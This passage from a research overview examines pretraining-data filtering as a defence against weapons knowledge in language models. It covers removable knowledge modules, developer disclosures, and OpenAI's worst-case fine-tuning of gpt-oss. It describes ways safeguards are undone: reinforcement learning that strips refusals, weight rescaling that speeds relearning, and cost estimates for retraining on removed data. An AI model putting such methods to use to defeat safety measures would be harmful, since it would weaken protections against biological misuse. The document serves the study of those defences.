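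The barrier is still very low. DETER's 2.09 million tokens are about 51 fine-tuning steps, or 0.010% of what the model processed in pretraining. The smallest DETER model took 0.017%, so resistance as a share of pretraining did not grow with model size. Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack on their two largest models. DETER's medical exam scores stayed lower than document filtering's, but by the end token filtering kept scores just as low as DETER did. The twentyfold advantage may therefore not extend to the facts that exams test.

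An attacker might also find a quicker way to train the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the absence of information doesn't determine how fast a model can learn it later. In one experiment, rescaling some of the attention weights, which required no further training or data, raised accuracy after 293 updates on the attacker's training examples from 58.5% to 69.3%. Such rescaling can leave the model's outputs unchanged. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best learning rate, but not for methods like this.

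Nobody has compared DETER with SGTM or GRAM under the same attack. Their recovery figures can't be compared directly because the tests used different models, texts and targets. Undoing an ordinary filter took 85 million tokens in the weak-filter test on Wikipedia and 0.10 million in the medical test.

### Giving vetted users the missing knowledge

Removable modules could let a company offer the public a model without virology knowledge and offer approved biologists a version with it. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab. Companies already restrict some models to certain customers, but a customer usually gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker at every task. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI, similarly argues that controls on one capability are less likely to damage general usefulness than controls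 on the whole model.

The full version has to be good enough for experts to want it. SGTM's standard version is not. Even before deletion, it had an 85% compute penalty on biology, presumably because so few weights could learn from text labelled as biology. A looser version, with more reserved units and some shared weights, reduced this penalty to 30%, but its penalty after deletion was 88%, so it removed less than the weak filter. GRAM did better, with a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology when the module was on.

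The arrangement works only if the company keeps the full weights private, because anyone who obtained them could switch every module on. The company could still release an open-weight version after deleting the modules. That version would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a filtered model.

The company also has to decide who needs which subject, verify applicants' identities, and prevent them from sharing or losing control of their accounts. Separate modules limit the damage from a mistake, since a person wrongly approved for virology doesn't also get access to cybersecurity. But they don't make it easier to decide whom to approve, and strict vetting would exclude some legitimate researchers.

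Public users could also paste virology papers into a prompt. A participant in the online discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues argues that removal is still useful because users have to supply much more information, which a company can monitor. Monitoring again depends on private weights. No one has shown how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot without spreading knowledge between its modules. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

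A simpler option for a private model is to keep the knowledge in the ordinary weights and control access with a marker. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model refuses dangerous questions unless the company's software puts a marker at the start of the reply. This avoids separate modules, but the full capability stays in the model, so someone who finds a way around the marker could use it.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try to restrict access to some of a model's knowledge while releasing its weights publicly. Everyone downloads the same weights, but approved users also get a secret key that rearranges about 5% of them. In a model with 180 million parameters, the rearranged version recalled all 400 invented biographies on which the team had trained it, and the public version recalled none. The researchers report that the separation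 resists fine-tuning, but they tested it only on harmless stand-ins in models of up to 650 million parameters. If the key leaked, the developer could not change it for copies people had already downloaded.

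## What developers of released language models disclose and what critics object to

The language models in these experiments are small, and hardly anybody uses them. Companies that train widely used models could run much better experiments, but the ones discussed here publish little about what they filter. A company's report is weaker evidence than a paired training run, because outsiders can't check it and it rarely includes a measured effect. The fullest account is of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, but even that account can't show how much the filter achieved.

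### What the companies report removing

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The one-sentence description gives no threshold, error rate or share of documents removed.

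The start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, with about 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has about 40 pages on safety, including one paragraph on filtering. The company removed duplicates, NSFW content and personal data. The report mentions no filter for weapons, though the company promises to detect "individual harms" in future training data. Beam therefore seems to avoid discussing weapons mainly because of refusal training, which a user can undo by fine-tuning.

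On a public page of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) writes that it cleaned the training data of its Claude 5.5 models with methods "including deduplication and classification". A classifier could be filtering out spam, pornography or text about nerve agents, so readers can't tell from this description what Anthropic removed. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before Chen and colleagues at the company published their experiment with a weapons filter.

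Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. As with video generators, a developer that discloses nothing may be filtering carefully or not at all.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, has publicly recommended filtering pretraining data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the policy group Concordia AI, calls filtering one of the most durable defences available. The framework gives advice to developers in general and doesn't describe the data used to train any GLM model.

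### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

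First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including those in WMDP. They also had another model insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The team compared the result with OpenAI's private model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The last row of the table covers four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

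| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

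OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold, and the company released it. The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to them than it is, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models and tested most of them without a browser.

Outside reviewers sent OpenAI 22 recommendations on the method, and it acted on 11. The recommendations OpenAI describes concern the attack and the tests, and none involves checking the data filter. OpenAI also trained a version of the model for hacking, but its hacking ability improved only slightly. That result has little bearing on the filter, which targeted weapons knowledge.

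### What the study shows about the filter

The gpt-oss model may have stayed below the threshold because of the filter, or because it wasn't capable enough to cross the threshold even without filtering. To find out which, OpenAI would have needed to train an unfiltered version and run the same attack on both.

The nearest substitute was o4-mini, a private model with similar scores on general tests. Besides applying the weapons filter, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets for gpt-oss. It had not made this cut for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing as well, the two models performed about equally. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and added that attackers might not get quick wins from giving gpt-oss more biology text either.

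Neither conclusion is secure, because the two models may differ in many ways besides their biology data. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing a subject, since a model that sees 50 descriptions of a technique instead of 100 will probably still learn it. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the weapons filter. If it had, the comparison tests only the effect of halving the biology data.

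Most of the improvement in biology came from the browser and from removing refusals. A model that can search depends less on the text that a filter removed, so a test that allows searching will tend to understate the filter's effect.

The most direct attack on a filter is to train the model on the removed documents, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins. Wallace and colleagues list this as something that might have made gpt-oss more capable, but they did not try it. Their hypothetical attacker could easily have paid for the computing. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50 for 305 million tokens, on a model using 6.9 billion parameters for each token. The larger gpt-oss model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Even if its size made training 100 times as expensive, the attack would cost about $5,000. A real attacker would have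 to find the removed documents, but OpenAI presumably still had them.

Training a twin of the smaller model on unfiltered data would have been expensive, but OpenAI could have afforded it, though few universities could. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger model and just over a tenth of that for the smaller one. The twin would therefore have taken a little over 200,000 hours, about 14 times what O'Brien and colleagues needed for each of their models.

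In one encouraging result from the model card, the larger model scored almost as well as o3 and clearly better than o4-mini and GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of realistic conversations about health. The filter and the reduced biology data evidently did not prevent good medical answers. But nobody can tell whether the answers would have been better without these measures, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without them. The result also may not apply to a virologist's questions, which are rather different from a patient's.

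### Whether closed models need a filter

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has argued publicly that when a company keeps its weights private and has other protections, filtering might hurt honest biologists more than it helps prevent misuse. According to Wei, Anthropic looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. He says that removing only text directly about weapons had little effect, and that a filter broad enough to work would probably have removed much ordinary biology and chemistry.

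This may differ little from the result that Chen and colleagues published, although it sounds like a reversal. Their 33% reduction was a drop of 2.9 points on an exam, which people could reasonably call either a success or a small effect. Wei gave no figures and did not describe the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether good filters failed or the company tried only simple ones.

Anthropic's safety assessments support Wei's conclusion. The company treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, as able to help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The model reached that level despite whatever Anthropic's "classification" removed from the training data. Either the classifiers didn't target weapons text or removing it wasn't enough.

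Still, the later safeguards are less dependable than the objection assumes. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the method Wei prefers, Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses". A classifier also works only while it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Data filtering would have applied to those chats because it affects the model's weights, and it would still apply if somebody stole the weights.

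Classifiers inconvenience biologists too. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 deliberately limit some research abilities that have both good and harmful uses. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, with an earlier model, a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to a less capable model. But a company can quickly exempt a trusted laboratory from a classifier. Giving that laboratory knowledge the model never learned would require further training or removable modules, which so far exist only in research models. For a closed model whose classifiers work and cover all of its traffic, the objection to filtering is hard to answer with the available evidence.

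### Looking up the missing facts, or working them out

Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. Tse and colleagues recommend filtering but accept this limit, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used dangerous facts when the prompt supplied them. The browser's contribution to the gpt-oss attack suggests that access to outside information makes a substantial difference in a capable model.

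One reply is that developers can also restrict the search tool. A company can block pages for a closed model, although Wei says Anthropic tried something similar and did not find it sufficient. The user of an open-weight model chooses the search tool, so the developer cannot restrict it. Searching therefore weakens filtering most in open-weight models, which have the fewest other protections.

Web search can find only what is online. For one of OpenAI's tests, scientists wrote up protocols from their own laboratory work that were not available online and added errors for the models to find. Every model scored below 36.4%, the level of a strong expert. A data filter can't remove such unpublished knowledge either. A model that becomes good at these problems will do it by reasoning from ordinary laboratory science, which nobody proposes to delete.

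A harder objection is that a capable model may reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining data. Wei's report about narrow filters fits this, as does the finding that the largest protein models learned about viruses from similar non-viral proteins. In the experiments, however, filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though even the largest was far smaller than the leading models.

Some facts should be easier to reconstruct than others. A chemist can often work out a reaction from general principles, but the result of a particular experiment may depend on details that no principle predicts. Filtering should work better on facts like these. But developers can't easily sort the facts in a subject this way beforehand because, as Tse and colleagues point out, researchers have not established which training text produces which abilities.

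### The same filter in a censor's hands

The filtering methods used to remove virology from training data can also remove accounts of a massacre in a country's history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making AI safe are also tools for censorship. They cite reporting that Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". They also describe an indirect effect, in which Western companies' models can give censored answers in Simplified Chinese because the state has already censored the Chinese text available for training.

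These critics don't want safety research to stop, and their comparison suggests that filtering is the most difficult option for a censor. It requires control of the whole pretraining process and far more computing than refusal training. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

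Filtering is attractive for keeping weapons knowledge out of models because it is hard to undo, but that would also make it useful to a censor. Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, and "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek R1 are already public. If a model had never learned the history a censor wanted hidden, however, removing its refusals would not restore that knowledge. Someone would have to supply the missing accounts, which is much harder where they aren't freely available.

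More disclosure would help with this objection. If a developer published its definition of harmful text, the share of documents it removed and a random sample of them, readers could check whether a weapons filter was also removing political text. O'Brien and colleagues published details of this kind. A complete list of the removed documents would direct attackers to harmful material, so a company might show it only to auditors. Ball and Hackemann also call for better auditing.

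### Why open weights strengthen the case, and who disagrees

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer argue that it has other protections. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to put more effort into the training data and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

Staged release can give defenders some time to prepare. Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control than if it had published everything on the first day.

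Bengio and colleagues write that removing harmful examples from pretraining data can be ten times more effective than later defences at preventing hostile fine-tuning, but may also reduce useful abilities. The tenfold figure is better read as one result than as a general rule, because the advantage over unlearning in the medical experiments depended heavily on the kind of filter.

Others doubt that filtering protects open weights at all. Creţu and colleagues reached that conclusion for images of children, and Maiwald and colleagues undid the filtering of their protein models for less than $80. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models require so much hardware and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them, and those groups are also the most able to undo a filter. Amateurs can run smaller models, such as the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on a computer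 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Filtering a model of that size could stop people who can run it but can't retrain it, at least until somebody shares a restored copy.

Developers may have little reason to filter if they judge each release against the models already available. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. OpenAI reasoned similarly, and its case became easier to make when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during its tests. By this standard, a developer gets little credit for removing knowledge that a rival's model still has. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level of capability.
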